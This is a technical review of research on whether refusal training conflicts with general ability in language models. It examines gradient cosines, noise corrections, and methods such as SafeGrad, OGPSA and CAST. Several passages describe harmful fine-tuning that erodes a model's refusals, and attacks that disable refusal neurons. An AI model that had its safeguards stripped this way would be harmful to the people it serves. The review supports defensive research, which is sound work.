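Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, but that the same code did not have this effect when the user asked for it for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared gradients from these two datasets in the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Gradients from the same dataset were often aligned, while gradients from different datasets were often orthogonal or opposed. The two datasets contain identical answers, so the difference must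 come from the requests.

The opposition is less certain, because Giordani centred the gradients by subtracting a mean before calculating the cosines. If this was the mean over both datasets, centring alone could have produced the opposition. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. A study that centres its gradients should also report the cosines before centring.

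#### Do the inputs have to be the same?

In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) argue that gradients show how two tasks are related only if the tasks share inputs. They trained small networks to predict properties of molecules, such as different kinds of toxicity. For each pair of properties, they compared the cosine between the gradients with the correlation between the measured values. They then reduced the overlap, defined as the number of molecules used in both tasks divided by the number used in either.

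| Overlap | Correlation between gradient cosines and measured relationships |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

The midpoint of the drop, estimated from a fitted curve, was 29.7%, and Zhang and Cheng recommend an overlap of at least 40%. At full overlap, cosines also predicted which pairs of toxicity tasks would benefit from joint training, with a correlation of 0.71. Gradient conflict was a much weaker predictor in the image experiments by Royer and colleagues and by Mueller and colleagues.

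Gradients from separate samples can show how two tasks are related, although Zhang and Cheng claim to prove that they carry no such information when the tasks share no inputs. They argue that these gradients are independent once the model's parameters are fixed, but independent samples can still be informative about the tasks they come from. For example, the gradients of two separate batches of mathematics problems both estimate the average mathematics gradient, so their cosine approaches 1 as the batches grow, provided that the average is not zero. If one batch contains chemistry problems instead, the cosine approaches the one between the average mathematics and chemistry gradients. Using separate samples does add noise to the measured cosine, which more data can reduce.

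Some of their own results also count against the claim. On a set of 21 kinases, a family of enzymes, the average overlap was only about 20%, but the correlation was 0.67. They reply that the overlap ranged from 5% to 60% and that the pairs with high overlap drove the result. That may be right, but it leaves the pairs with little overlap untested. The threshold is also uncertain, because they calculated the measured relationships, their standard of comparison, from the shared molecules. That standard also becomes less reliable when there are fewer shared molecules, and they attribute about half of the decline to this.

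In language models, Yi and colleagues calculated gradients for a user's data and for a separate set of safety examples. The cosine between the two gradients fell steadily, from 0.02 to −0.16, as the share of harmful examples in the user's data rose. The harmful examples and the safety examples came from the same source, so some of the change probably reflects the text in the two datasets becoming more similar.

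The inputs for the safety and capability gradients should come from similar distributions but need not be identical. Using the same prompts for both can distort the result, since an unusual prompt will affect both gradients in related ways. With matched pairs, a researcher can avoid this by taking the safety gradient from one half of the pairs and the capability gradient from the other half.

### Choosing the weights and allowing for the optimizer

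To predict the damage from training every weight, a developer needs the inner product over all of them. Measuring a single layer takes less compute and helps to locate a conflict. Cai and colleagues used only the query projection matrix in each attention layer, so that they could assign every gradient to a particular attention head. Giordani used only the output projection of the last attention layer.

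The cosine in a single layer can misrepresent the whole model, because inner products add across layers but cosines do not. Suppose the safety and capability gradients both have length 1 in one layer, with a cosine of −0.9, and length 5 in another, with a cosine of 0.1. The inner products are −0.9 and 2.5, so the total is 1.6 and the overall cosine is about 0.06. A plain gradient step on the safety loss would therefore lower the capability loss, despite the conflict in the first layer.

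Many developers use LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two small matrices, BA, so the relevant gradients are those for A and B. B usually starts at zero, so the gradient for A is initially zero too. The gradient for B contains only the part of W's gradient that passes through A, which starts out random. With rank 8, the setting Yi and colleagues used, A has only eight rows, so the cosine can vary with the random starting values. Averaging over several starts reduces this variation.

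The optimizer matters too, because the usual choice, Adam, doesn't step directly against the gradient. For each weight, it divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. On the first step, this moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by almost the same amount, with the direction set by the gradient's sign. In the earlier example, the safety gradient is (3, 1) and the capability gradient is (−1, 2), so a plain safety step with η = 0.1 raises the capability loss by 0.1. Adam's first step with the same η moves the parameters by (−0.1, −0.1), which lowers the capability loss by 0.1 even though the gradients conflict.

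*Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) found that the optimizer also affects comparisons between methods. The team trained image models on several tasks with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds up recent gradients without rescaling the update for each weight. Of the runs that no other run matched or beat on every task, 42 used Adam and 7 used momentum. In one setup, CAGrad had the best average result with momentum, but a simple loss-weighting method did best with Adam. The team suggests that part of Adam's advantage comes from its rescaling. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies its gradient by ten, but Adam cancels most of this increase, at least for weights that only one loss affects.

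The remedy is to calculate the update Δθ that the optimizer would make and take its inner product with the capability gradient. A positive value means the update would damage capability. This method also accounts for momentum and for weight decay, a slight shrinking of all the weights that AdamW, a common variant of Adam, applies at each step. Unlike the inner product of two gradients, this measure is not symmetric, so the effect of capability training on safety must be measured separately.

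### The statistics

Researchers use five main statistics to summarize the comparison. In the table, n is the number of weights, P projects a vector onto a d-dimensional subspace, and the third column gives the typical value for random vectors.

| Statistic | Formula | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | ⟨g_safe, g_cap⟩ | averages 0 |
| Cosine similarity | ⟨g_safe, g_cap⟩ / (‖g_safe‖ ‖g_cap‖) | about 1/√n in size |
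| Energy share in a subspace | ‖P g_safe‖² / ‖g_safe‖² | d/n |
| Sign agreement | share of weights where g_safe and g_cap have the same sign | 50% |
| Fisher-weighted quadratic form | ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ | ‖Δθ‖² tr(F) / 2n |

The inner product is hard to compare between models because it depends on the scale of both losses. The cosine does not measure the amount of damage, so it is best to report both.

The energy share measures how much of a gradient lies in a chosen subspace, such as the one spanned by the gradients of many capability tasks. For a single direction, it is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradient and that direction. In the worked example it is 0.02, so projection loses 2% of the safety progress. The energy share has no sign, so a large value could mean either conflict or cooperation.

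Sign agreement treats every weight equally, however small its gradient. In the worked example, the gradients agree in sign on one of the two weights, the rate expected by chance, although their inner product is negative. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) provides a baseline from training on several phrasings of the same prompts. At least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients lost about a fifth of their length. Yet the cosines between phrasings were consistently positive and relatively high. The rate of sign conflict also depends on how many gradients are compared. With random signs, at least two would disagree on 50% of weights for two gradients and 94% for five. A high rate of sign conflict between safety and capability would therefore mean little without the same figure for paraphrases.

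The Fisher-weighted quadratic form, ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, estimates how far an update Δθ will change the model's predictions, measured as a KL divergence, even where the gradient of a KL loss is zero. If two weights have Fisher values of 100 and 1, with no interaction between them, moving the first by 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.5 and moving the second by 0.1 gives 0.005. The prompts used to calculate F determine whether the result concerns safety or capability. For a model with billions of weights, F is too large to store, but ΔθᵀFΔθ can be calculated without storing it, as the average of (∇ log π · Δθ)² over responses that the model generates. Springer and colleagues instead compressed the gradients of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers by random projection and estimated F from 100 safe responses. The quadratic form is never negative, so it can't distinguish an improvement from damage.

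### Baselines and noise

Random vectors are the simplest baseline but far too lenient. In a model with eight billion weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so a measured cosine of 0.02 is about 1,800 times as large. Almost any two real tasks would exceed this baseline, because they use the same layers and many of the same words.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats the small size of these cosines as a problem. It reports values of about 0.006 over all parameters, even where the relationship was significant, and proposes using only the 1,000 weights that safety training changed most. In one weight matrix, this raised the cosine from 0.029 to 0.119. But using fewer weights also raises the baseline for random vectors, to about 0.03 for 1,000 weights, so a larger cosine is not necessarily stronger evidence.

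#### Controls from other tasks

A more useful baseline is the cosine between two capabilities, such as mathematics and coding, measured with the same method and the same number of examples. If safety conflicts with mathematics no more than coding does, the conflict is not specific to safety. *PiKE* (2025) reports that in large-scale language model training, gradients from different tasks are usually aligned or close to orthogonal. A cosine near zero between safety and capability would therefore be unremarkable.

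Gradient conflict between examples of the same task provides another control. In the image experiments of Elich and colleagues, gradients from different examples of one task could conflict even more than gradients from different tasks. Conflicts between individual safety and capability examples are therefore weak evidence of entanglement unless they are clearly more common than conflicts between pairs of capability examples.

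A near-zero cosine between two tasks' gradients can still reflect a consistent relationship rather than noise. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) measured gradients for 112 robot tasks, which form 6,216 pairs. The average cosine was between −0.0002 and 0.0042, and in some setups almost half of the pairs were negative, as if the gradients were random. But when the measurement was repeated on new samples, the same pairs tended to keep the same sign. They did so more often than expected by chance, which was estimated by shuffling the task labels independently in each repeat. A similar test for language models would check whether the same capabilities conflict with safety when the measurement is repeated.

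#### Split-half cosines

A researcher can check how noisy a gradient is by splitting the examples for one task into two random halves, calculating a gradient from each, and taking the cosine between them. A value near 1 means the gradient is well estimated, and a value near 0 means it is mostly noise. Repeating this with many random splits gives a more stable figure.

The reliability of cosine estimates can depend heavily on the number of samples. In *GradAlign* (2026), which used gradients from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the correlation between two independent sets of estimates rose from 0.30 with 32 sampled answers per problem to 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. Du and colleagues used only the sign of the cosine in most of their experiments, because it is easier to estimate from small batches than the exact value. Even so, in one of their image experiments the method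 took about 15,000 steps to start blocking a harmful second task.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) applies split-half cosines to directions in a model's activations, where the algebra is the same as for gradients. Two estimates of the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had a cosine of 0.978 to 0.994, depending on the layer, only because they used different samples. An earlier study had reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of a model and its compressed version without giving the sample size, so we can't tell whether 0.996 is high. Varshney recommends estimating the noise in the same model that produced the cosine, since another version may be noisier. For gradients, this means repeating the split-half test at every checkpoint.

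#### Correcting for noise

Noise makes a cosine smaller on average. If the safety and capability gradients come from separate samples, their noise is unrelated and doesn't change the expected inner product. But it does make both vectors longer, and the cosine divides by their lengths. The split-half cosine r is roughly the share of a gradient's squared length that is signal, which gives

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_safe × r_cap).

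*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same formula to correct correlations between noisy measurements. If the measured cosine is 0.02 and the split-half cosines are 0.3 for safety and 0.5 for capability, the corrected cosine is 0.02/√0.15, or about 0.05.

This assumes that each half contains as many examples as were used to measure the cosine. If the 0.02 came from the full datasets, the split-half values underestimate the reliability of the full-data gradients. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), adjusts for this and raises the values to 0.46 and 0.67, which makes the corrected cosine about 0.036.

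Even after correction, the interference in this example is weak. If the sign were negative, projecting away the conflict of −0.05 would reduce the safety progress by only 0.25%, to first order.

The correction fails when a gradient is almost entirely noise. With split-half cosines of 0.01 and 0.02, a measured cosine of 0.02 would correct to 1.4, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. This is likely to happen with a loss that the model already fits well, and the solution is more data or a different loss. The correction also does not remove the effect of mismatched text, because that difference is the same in every sample. If the measured cosine is within the noise, the study detected no conflict, which is a weaker finding than that safety and capability are separable.

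## Conflict between refusal training and general ability

Much of the evidence on whole-model conflict comes from research on fine-tuning services. A customer uploads data, and the provider uses it to train a model that already refuses harmful requests. Yi and colleagues, who developed SafeGrad for this setting, compared the gradient of the customer's task with a safety gradient as they replaced a growing share of the customer's data with harmful prompts and answers.

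| Harmful share of the data | Cosine with the safety gradient |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 |
| 25% | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.09 |
| 75% | −0.13 |
| 100% | −0.16 |

SafeGrad doesn't specify which model, loss or training step produced these figures. Its default setup fine-tunes Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, with LoRA on SST2, a task of classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative. The safety loss was probably cross-entropy on refusals, since SafeGrad's KL loss would tend to give a negative cosine even for harmless data.

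The steady fall in cosine is mostly arithmetic, because the gradient of a mixed dataset is the weighted average of the gradients of its parts. If the harmless and harmful parts had equally long gradients at right angles to each other, the cosines for the purely harmless and purely harmful datasets would be enough to predict values of −0.03, −0.10 and −0.15 for the three mixtures, close to what Yi and colleagues measured. The table also shows that training a model to answer harmful requests conflicts with training it to refuse them, as expected. Training it to classify film reviews does not conflict with refusal training (the cosine is 0.02), and this is the only finding in the table that concerns ability.

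### Why a small projection could matter

At each step, SafeGrad computes one gradient on the customer's data and another on trusted safety examples (100 in most experiments). If the two conflict, it removes the part of the customer's gradient that lies along the safety gradient. It then adds the safety gradient and updates the model. PCGrad would adjust both gradients this way.

Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on 1,000 training examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. They then gave the model 1,000 harmful prompts and measured the percentage of responses that a classifier flagged as unsafe. This harmful score averaged 4.0% with SafeGrad and 49.4% with plain fine-tuning, while accuracy on SST2 was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% without it. SST2 is an easy task, so GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, is a better test of ability. On GSM8K, SafeGrad had a lower harmful score than plain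 fine-tuning (3.8% compared with 33.2%) and higher accuracy (66.2% compared with 60.0%).

Even at a cosine of −0.16, projection keeps √(1 − 0.16²) = 98.7% of the gradient's length. The small part it removes causes all the first-order damage to safety, and that damage also depends on the gradients' lengths. Suppose the safety gradient has length 1 and the customer's gradient has length 50. At learning rate η, a step along their sum raises the safety loss by η(0.16 × 50 − 1) = 7η without projection, but lowers it by η with projection.

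A developer could get the same step without projection by giving the safety gradient a weight of 9 instead of 1. If the two gradients were equally long, the equivalent weight would be only 1.16. As with PCGrad, projection amounts to reweighting the losses, and it increases the safety weight most when the safety gradient is short. The safety gradient is likely to be short early in fine-tuning, when the model still refuses nearly everything it should.

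A small conflict can also build up over many steps. With 25% harmful data, the cosine stayed negative throughout training. If 1,000 equally long steps each moved the model 0.05 step lengths in the same harmful direction, they would add up to 50 step lengths. The same number of steps in random directions would partly cancel and carry the model only about 32 step lengths. The safety gradient changes direction during training, so the real build-up is probably smaller.

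### Projection or the KL loss?

Yi and colleagues report four runs that help to separate the effects of projection and SafeGrad's KL loss, all with 20% harmful data:

| Method | Harmful score | SST2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 32.7% | 93.8% |
| Projection with cross-entropy on refusals | 11.7% | 93.7% |
| Projection with the KL loss | 4.4% | 93.5% |

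Replacing cross-entropy with the KL loss lowered the harmful score by 7.3 points. The advantage was larger with fewer safety examples. In a separate test with only 10, the harmful score was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with cross-entropy.

The 21-point drop between the second and third rows could come from projection or from the safety examples' greater weight, since both changed. Mixing 100 safety examples with 1,000 others gives the safety examples about 9% of the weight. SafeGrad computes their gradient separately and adds it at full weight in every step, so they have about ten times as much weight relative to the customer's data. A run with this weight and no projection would show how much projection adds, but Yi and colleagues don't have one. They also have no run with the KL loss alone.

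Two other studies suggest that matching the original model's predictions can preserve much of its safety without projection. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested several methods from continual learning, including A-GEM and dark experience replay (DER). A-GEM uses the same projection rule as SafeGrad but never adds the safety gradient. DER replaces projection with a penalty on squared differences between the model's logits (the scores it turns into probabilities) and those of the safety-trained model on stored safety examples. Across three tasks and three model families, DER preserved safety better than A-GEM and the other methods, whether the customer data was harmless or partly harmful. A-GEM may have done worse because the safety gradient of a model that already refuses well is mostly noise.

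Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested the two ways of using stored safety examples separately. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, adding 500 stored examples to the 5,000 for each task. The stored examples paired 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. In some runs they trained the model directly on these responses, and in others they trained it only to match the original model's logits.

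On Mistral, matching logits lowered the rate of harmful answers by 5.4 points compared with the original model and raised refusals of harmless requests by 5.1 points. Training on the responses lowered the rate of harmful answers by 51.1 points, but it raised refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones by 53.4 points. The two methods differed in the same way on Llama. Combining them had little effect on task scores but still changed how often the models refused harmless requests. SafeGrad could likewise increase these refusals without the change showing in its accuracy on SST2 or GSM8K.

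### How often do the gradients conflict?

*NeuronGuard* reports frequent conflict when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST2, but does not give a count. This appears to contradict the cosine of 0.02 that Yi and colleagues found for harmless data, but both could be true because gradients from small batches are noisy. If the cosine averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05 between batches, it would be negative in about a third of steps.

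The safety objectives also differ. NeuronGuard defends against attacks that disable the neurons most involved in refusal by training the model to refuse even with those neurons switched off. This is harder than ordinary refusal and probably produces a larger gradient. When the safety and task gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random and removes the component that opposes the other.

Removing the projection lowered accuracy on SST2 from 92% to 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and raised the success rate of an attack on those neurons from 4% to 80%. This is the strongest evidence here that projection itself matters, but conflict doesn't fully explain the results. Projecting both gradients should also remove the conflict, yet it gave an accuracy of only 66%. For any pair of conflicting gradients, the random version's average update lies exactly halfway between the plain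 sum and the update with both projected, so it is hard to see why it scored 92% when those two scored 59% and 66%. Randomness may have helped in some other way, or training may have been unstable.

### Low-rank safety gradients

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety at One Shot* that safety gradients occupy only a few directions. If so, a developer might find it easier to keep them separate from capability. The researchers first fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them for ten passes on a single refusal of a question about bypassing security checks.

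| Model | Harmful answers originally | After harmful training | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair hardly affected ability. When the harmful examples were part of a larger dataset for writing database queries, the Llama model scored 97.3 on that task before the repair and 97.1 after it.

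To explain this, Zhang and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the gradient of each weight matrix. This splits the gradient into simple components, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength called its singular value. The squared singular values add up to the gradient's squared length, or energy. The gradient of a large weight matrix in these models can have thousands of components, but the 20 strongest held 86% of the energy in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen.

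Some of this concentration reflects the length of the text. Each token adds the outer product of one error vector and one activation vector to the gradient, so a 40-token example can have at most 40 components. The published figures probably cover more text than that or include rounding error, since 2% to 5% of the energy lies beyond the first 100 components. Without the same figures for short answers about cooking or history, we can't tell whether safety gradients are unusually concentrated.

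#### Is safety simple, or are refusals alike?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the gradient of one refusal with the average gradient of their safety set of 256 harmful requests from 11 categories. Their measure of overlap is 0 if the output directions of the two gradients are perpendicular and 1 if one set of directions contains the other. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94 for three general refusals.

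The overlap expected by chance depends on how many directions the comparison includes. With 4,096 output directions, a random direction has an average overlap of 0.005 with a set of 20 and 1 with the full set. A batch of 256 refusals contains enough tokens to cover most of the 4,096, so a high overlap means little unless the comparison keeps only the strongest directions. The measure also ignores sign and strength, so two gradients could score 1 and still push the model in opposite ways.

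Most of the refusals are one or two short sentences that begin with "I cannot" and end with general advice, and one of the three general prompts merely asks how to cause damage. Because the refusals are so alike, their gradients would probably overlap even if deciding what to refuse were complicated. A useful control would be 256 equally short answers that share a harmless opening.

The refusals all greatly reduced harmful answers, but by different amounts. The Llama 2 model initially gave harmful answers to 95.2% of requests. Training on a single refusal about illegal activity reduced this to 0.6%, while training on one about malware reduced it only to 16.4%. The general refusals reduced it to between 0.0% and 0.3%.

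One example can't teach a model which requests are harmful. The repaired models still did their tasks, so they must have kept most of their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the example mainly restored their tendency to refuse. Zhang and colleagues also applied the strongest components of the gradient directly to the weights, at different strengths. Safety recovered fully at strengths of about 1.0 to 1.2, but above 1.2 task performance fell quickly because the model started refusing harmless requests. These components therefore seem to make the model more likely to refuse any request, and its existing ability to tell requests apart prevents this only at lower strengths.

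The results support the claim that refusing is a simple response, and that a small change can restore it in a model that still recognizes harm. They don't support the broader claim that safety is simple. Low rank also doesn't imply low interference, since a capability gradient could lie along the same few directions.

### Projecting safety away from capability

SafeGrad protects safety from a customer's task. OGPSA, short for orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment, protects ability from safety training, which is closer to the original question about the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues describe the method, which works as follows:

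1. Choose a few small sets of general examples. The main experiments use one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with about 200 examples each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each set. Remove any overlap between these gradients so that they are at right angles, and discard any that are nearly redundant.
3. Subtract from each safety gradient its components along these directions, then take a step along what remains.
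4. Recompute the directions every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning, or every 5 in DPO.

This direction lowers the safety loss faster than any other that leaves the general losses unchanged to first order. Sun and colleagues stress that the result is local and does not guarantee that benchmark scores will not fall.

Unlike SafeGrad, OGPSA removes these components whatever their sign. In the worked example, the safety gradient is (3, 1). If the capability gradient were (1, −2) instead of (−1, 2), a safety step would improve capability, but OGPSA would still change the gradient to (2.8, 1.4) and lose that benefit.

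#### Results

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after supervised safety training followed by DPO. StrongReject and WildChat test safety, IFEval tests instruction following, AdvGLUE covers language tasks with adversarial wording, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. In the weight averaging column, the model blends the weights from before and after ordinary safety training.

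| Benchmark | Original model | Ordinary safety training | Weight averaging | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 83.3 | 94.5 |
| WildChat | 15.8 | 59.4 | 36.0 | 45.8 |
| IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 62.1 | 57.7 |
| AdvGLUE | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| SimpleQA | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

OGPSA recovered more than half of the lost instruction-following ability but lost some safety. It preserved more safety than weight averaging at similar AdvGLUE and MMLU scores, so its gains did not come only from weakening the safety training.

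Sun and colleagues summarize ten benchmarks by their average percentage change from the original model. OGPSA raised this average gain from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A percentage change heavily weights benchmarks with low starting scores, and the improvement on Llama depends entirely on SimpleQA. Without that benchmark, ordinary training would have the higher average, 31.4% compared with 28.6%. Sun and colleagues treat the individual scores as their main evidence, which seems right. Some of the drop on SimpleQA under ordinary training may also come from refusals.

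#### Does the projection explain the results?

Some of the ablations, all with DPO on Qwen, support the interference explanation. SimpleQA was 1.6% under ordinary training and 1.9% when only the helpfulness gradient was protected. Protecting only the truthfulness gradient raised it to 3.2%. Using directions that were computed once and never updated gave no protection, leaving the score at 1.5%. Neither the choice of examples nor the updates should matter this much if any small disturbance to the safety gradient had the same effect.

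With DPO on Qwen, OGPSA raised the StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6, and updating the directions every 2 steps raised it to 80.6. The first-order effect of projection can't explain these gains, because projection can only shorten the safety gradient, which should slow the fall in the safety loss. The extra safety must come from something else, perhaps from the DPO loss being an imperfect measure of actual refusals.

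The size of the conflict is also unknown. Sun and colleagues leave diagnostics of gradient conflict to future work, so we can't tell whether OGPSA typically removed 1% of the safety gradient or 30%. This figure would measure entanglement better than the benchmark scores do, because it shows how much safety progress had to be given up.

### When the two datasets overlap

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, trace the conflict to the data. They consider a model that minimises the task loss plus λ times a safety loss, and prove an upper limit on how far its task loss can end up above the best possible value:

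task gap ≤ λ Σ p(x) KL(x)

The sum covers only prompts x that occur in both datasets. Here p(x) is the prompt's share of the safety data, and KL(x) measures how much the safety answers to x differ from the task answers. If λ is 0.5, a tenth of the safety data consists of shared prompts, and KL(x) is 2 for each of them, the gap is at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. If the datasets share no prompts, the gap is zero.

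This loosely matches the pattern in SafeGrad's cosines. Harmful training examples resemble the safety prompts but have opposite answers, whereas film reviews don't resemble them at all. But the theory leaves out interference through shared parameters. The proof assumes that a single model can give the ideal safety answers on safety prompts and the ideal task answers on all task prompts. Gradient measurements are meant to help show whether a real network can do this without losing safety or task performance. The result is also an upper limit, so it doesn't show that any trade-off is unavoidable, despite the word "fundamental" in the title.

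Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B, using general instructions with GPT-4 answers as the "alignment" data. They aimed to preserve those answers, not refusals. Fine-tuning on code, which overlaps little with such instructions, came closest to its best possible task loss. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a similar set of general instructions, left a larger gap. The experiment therefore supports the idea that data overlap matters, but it provides little evidence about refusal. The overlap that matters for refusal probably comes from harmless requests that look harmful, such as questions about killing a computer process.

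### What successful projection implies

Successful projection shows that refusal can be separated from the tested ability in that setting, even if the explanation for why it works is wrong. In the GSM8K results, for example, the model learned mathematics better than under plain fine-tuning and still refused most harmful requests.

The success of gradient projection is weak evidence that gradient conflict measures entanglement. Removing the conflict should help if it causes the damage. But if the conflict is too small to matter, projection barely changes the gradient, and training may succeed for other reasons, such as a better safety loss or a larger weight on safety. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing projection with two controls, one that uses the same safety loss and average safety weight without projection, and one that removes an equally large component of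 the gradient in a random direction. They could also test whether the tasks for which projection removes the most gradient are the ones that suffer most without it.

Projection also directly protects only the losses whose gradients it uses. OGPSA uses two directions in a model with billions of parameters, so it prevents first-order damage to only two losses. If scores on unrelated benchmarks don't fall either, this is most likely because their gradients overlap with those two or because safety training wasn't going to harm them much. Any claim of separability should also set a limit on refusals of harmless requests, because Mistral refused many more of them in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments.

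Among these studies, only SafeGrad gives a direct whole-model figure for harmless tasks, a cosine of 0.02 from one simple task. This is too little evidence to show that refusal and general ability are separable. An average over the model can hide strong conflict in individual attention heads, so Cai and colleagues measure each head separately. A cosine near zero also doesn't guarantee that a model will stay safe throughout training, since both of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmless tasks alone.

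## Whether safety occupies its own part of the network

Cai and colleagues measured conflict in individual attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on at each point in a text. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. For each head, they compared the gradient of a refusal loss with that of a loss on MMLU questions, using only the query matrix, which determines what the head looks for. In one analysis, they sorted the heads by this comparison into four equal groups. Their published averages convert to these cosines:

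| Quarter of heads | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most opposed | −0.26 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Second | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Most aligned | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The average cosine over all heads is only about 0.02 to 0.05 in each model, so the average alone would show no conflict. Sorting the heads exaggerates the spread a little, because heads whose cosines are too low by chance end up in the most opposed group. But a query matrix for one Llama head has about half a million weights, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.001.

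If conflict varies this much, a developer might be able to train safety only where this does little harm to capability. Safety might even have its own part of the network, which a developer could protect or an attacker could remove.

### Scoring each head

A head with strongly opposed gradients may do little damage if the model hardly uses it. Cai and colleagues' method, CAST (conflict-aware sparse tuning), therefore combines two measurements for each head h.

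The conflict term is O(h) = (1 − cosine)/2. It is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposed.

To calculate the sensitivity term, CAST switches off each head and records how much MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate change. It ranks the heads on each change, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and computes S(h) = exp(accuracy rank − refusal rank). The conflict score is C(h) = O(h) × S(h).

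Suppose two heads both have a cosine of −0.2, so O is 0.6 for each. The first ranks 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for refusal, so its S is 1.82 and its score is 1.09. The second has those ranks reversed, so its S is 0.55 and its score is 0.33. CAST would avoid training the first head and might train the second.

The published averages don't fit this formula. The two ranks should have the same average, so S should be below 1 about as often as above it. But when Cai and colleagues sorted Llama's heads by sensitivity, the four groups had average S values of 2.38, 1.86, 1.45 and 1.13. These are almost exactly the averages you would get if S were e raised to the power of a single rank spread evenly from 0 to 1. Perhaps switching off one head almost never changed the refusal rate, so the refusal rank had no effect, or perhaps Cai and colleagues ranked the differences a second time.

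CAST also leaves out the lengths of the gradients, although the first-order damage depends on them. Cai and colleagues use sensitivity to represent magnitude instead, but they measure it by switching a head off, which is a much larger change than a training step. They did not test the inner product of the gradients as a predictor.

### Training a quarter of the heads

To test the score, Cai and colleagues sorted the heads by C(h), trained one quarter of them with LoRA and froze the rest. The 10,000 training examples were split evenly between harmful and harmless requests, and half of each kind used adversarial wording. The table gives averages over three training runs. General ability is the average of two knowledge tests and two mathematics tests, and safety is the average of three tests with harmful or jailbreak prompts.

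| Model | Heads trained | MMLU | General ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 59.4 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| | All | 46.3 | 36.8 | 90.6 |
| | Random quarter | 52.6 | 57.8 | 94.4 |
| | High-conflict quarter | 48.5 | 56.0 | 91.8 |
| | Low-conflict quarter | 55.7 | 61.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen | None | 68.6 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| | All | 67.8 | 49.9 | 88.7 |
| | Random quarter | 67.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
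| | High-conflict quarter | 65.7 | 54.8 | 77.3 |
| | Low-conflict quarter | 68.3 | 73.3 | 81.5 |
| Mistral | None | 47.0 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| | All | 38.5 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| | Random quarter | 43.4 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| | High-conflict quarter | 27.8 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| | Low-conflict quarter | 47.6 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

In all three models, the low-conflict heads preserved the most general ability and the high-conflict heads the least, with random heads in between. On Mistral, the low-conflict heads also gained the least safety, but they still lost the least ability per point of safety gained. That loss was 0.19 points for Llama's low-conflict heads, 0.15 for Qwen's and 0.19 for Mistral's. It was about 0.30 for random heads in every model, and for high-conflict heads it was 0.41 in Llama, 1.10 in Qwen and 0.81 in Mistral.

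Most of the improvement over training every head came from training fewer heads. On Llama, training a random quarter of the heads instead of all of them raised general ability by 21 points and also improved safety. Choosing the low-conflict quarter instead of a random one raised general ability by another 3.5 points but lowered safety by 1.8 points.

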